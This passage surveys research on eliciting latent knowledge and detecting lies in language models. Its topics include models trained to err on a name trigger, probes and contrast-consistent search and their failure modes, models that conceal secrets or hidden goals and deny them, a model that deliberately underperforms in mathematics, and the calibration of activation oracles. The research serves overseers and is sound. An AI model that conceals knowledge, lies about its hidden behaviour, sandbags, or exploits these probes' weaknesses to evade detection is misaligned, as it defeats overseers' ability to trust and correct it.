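To measure how well a method transfers, researchers need the true answers but must withhold them from the method. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight open models on each of 12 sets of binary questions. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake if it contained "Bob". For addition, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

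A probe fitted only on Alice's prompts, where the model answers truthfully, could track either the truth or the answer the model is about to give, as in Jayabahu's flag game. Testing it on Bob's prompts shows which one it learned. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but some in later layers tracked the model's wrong answers.

Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on the trusted prompts. An overseer could apply this rule without any labels for the untrusted ones. They measured transfer as

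(AUROC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's mistakes in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them when it was trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. In a harder version, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75 percent of the gap.

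Results varied widely around that average. The method recovered 92 percent of the gap for judging whether reviews were positive but only 40 percent for science questions. Two question sets gave unstable values because their floor and ceiling were so close. The loss came mostly from the transfer, since a probe fitted with correct labels on Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of about 0.86. These results measure only ranking, so they don't show whether the probes' probabilities stayed calibrated.

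Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had stopped answering truthfully. They recorded the usual pattern of probe outputs across layers for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from it. With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. The method requires no examples of false answers, and an overseer could use it to decide when not to trust a correction fitted on other cases. But these models switched behaviour based on a name in the prompt, which may be easier to detect than a switch decided case by case.

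Later tests use models that hide something more specific. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word was not in the training data or the prompt, but they recovered it both by questioning the model and by analysing its hidden states.

Censored models let safety researchers study concealed knowledge without having to create models that conceal it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models have correct knowledge about politically sensitive topics but were trained to conceal it. The most effective ways to elicit this knowledge were writing the beginning of the model's answer, showing the model example answers, and training it to be honest on other material. For detecting lies,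 a language model that judged the answers performed close to an upper bound, and probes did about as well with less compute.

A test of lie detection also has to establish that the model is lying rather than mistaken. *Did you lie?* (2026) uses 13 trained models that discuss their hidden behaviour in their reasoning but deny it when asked. It excludes another model that did not lie consistently enough. None of the 13 was trained to evade the detectors, and the paper describes such training as an important next step.

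In *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers asked eight models with hidden goals whether they had just answered truthfully. A probe and the models' self-reports ranked lies above honest denials equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 each. With at most 2 percent of honest answers flagged, the probe caught 40 percent of the lies and the self-reports caught 39 percent. All four types of probe did worst on a model that deliberately underperformed in mathematics, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64.

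### Searching for truth without labels

If trusted labels are scarce, a researcher can look for something in the hidden states that behaves as truth should. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, rely on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋, and training minimizes

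[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero if the probabilities sum to 1. Assigning 0.5 to both would satisfy it, so the second term penalizes uncertainty and gives that solution a loss of 0.25. The probe could also achieve a low loss by detecting only the last word, "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average hidden state of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's hidden state, and do the same for the "No" versions.

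Across ten question sets and five models, CCS answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time after a correction for their bias towards one option, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. These averages exclude a sixth model, which had trained on most of the question sets. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS still reached 83.8 percent.

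The training loss is a squared error, as in the Brier score, but it compares the probe's outputs with each other, not with outcomes, so it can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose the direction that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could, in principle, identify the direction without labels.

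*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raises the more serious objection that the loss cannot single out truth. If h is 1 for questions with some yes-or-no property, such as an even number of words, and 0 for all others, then a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a loss of exactly zero, whatever the property. In the vault example, the human simulator would satisfy the loss perfectly, because it never reports that the diamond is both there and gone.

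The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes CCS finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and looked for a probe that would tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy at telling them apart fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word perfectly instead.

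In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, about the review. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In another test, Alice gave no opinion on the current example, but earlier examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer about companies while doing well on other topics. Two simpler methods, which find the main differences between hidden states without any consistency rule, stayed accurate in this test.

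If few properties behave like truth, a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people and groups believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. But their experiment doesn't establish that the probes found Alice's belief. A probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

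Labels from easy questions might help to select the right candidate. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions but only 15 percent when fitted on all questions, so its ability to learn from unlabelled hard questions was no advantage. However, CCS probes rarely switched to the model's false answers in later layers, whereas ordinary probes sometimes did.

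Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods alongside probes fitted on the easy task of comparing numbers. No method was reliable. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, nearly every method's predictions matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem reduced most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

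The methods' scores also didn't reliably show when to trust them. Some methods ranked correct mathematics solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.8, but their scores were similarly confident on political value judgements that have no correct answer. Combining several probes, or mixing easy labels with a label-free loss, helped in only some tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in real use, because an overseer without labels has no score that would get worse.

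### Asking a second model about the hidden states

A probe gives one number for a question the researcher chose in advance. An activation oracle is more flexible. It is a language model trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Telling FIBS*, an oracle separated lies from honest denials slightly better than the probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.94.

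The oracle is also a reporter, trained on about a million constructed examples with known answers, so its answers about unknown secrets depend on the same kind of transfer as any other correction. Its confidence also needs checking. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests this for four oracles with between 8 and 27 billion parameters. Each oracle had to name the secret word of a model that gave hints about it, as in the experiment by Cywiński and colleagues. There were 20 possible words and 6,000 test cases for each oracle.

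Torrielli and colleagues compared five sources of confidence. The three familiar ones were a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote, the probability of its answer's tokens, and agreement among 20 sampled answers. For the fourth, they offered the oracle five labels from "very low" to "very high" and used the probability of "very high". For the fifth, forced choice, they computed the probability of each of the 20 candidate words and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

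| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Forced choice | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The written number was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. But the probabilities the oracles assigned to the five labels contained some information about their own accuracy. The most likely label was nearly always "very high", so writing down only that label would have lost this information.

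When an oracle gave the wrong secret word in free text, it also still picked the correct one under forced choice in a third to a half of cases. Most of the wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". So an oracle that reads another model's hidden knowledge can leave information out of its own reports.

A good AUROC did not guarantee a good Brier score. For the smallest oracle, based on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.840 but a Brier score of 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.243 from always reporting the oracle's accuracy. Miscalibration cancelled the whole benefit of its discrimination. Agreement among samples had a Brier score of 0.163, compared with 0.240 for a constant report.

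Recalibrating on half of the cases gave nearly every source a low ECE, even written numbers that were higher for wrong answers, but it could not add discrimination. Labels from five known secret words were enough to choose how much randomness to use when sampling, and this choice brought the ECE on the other words close to the best found. Using a setting chosen this way on a real secret assumes that the oracle reads the secret the same way as the practice words.

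An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no labelled examples of it and no list of candidates for forced choice. Torrielli and colleagues recommend first checking by hand the answers that the samples agree on most or that have the highest probability.
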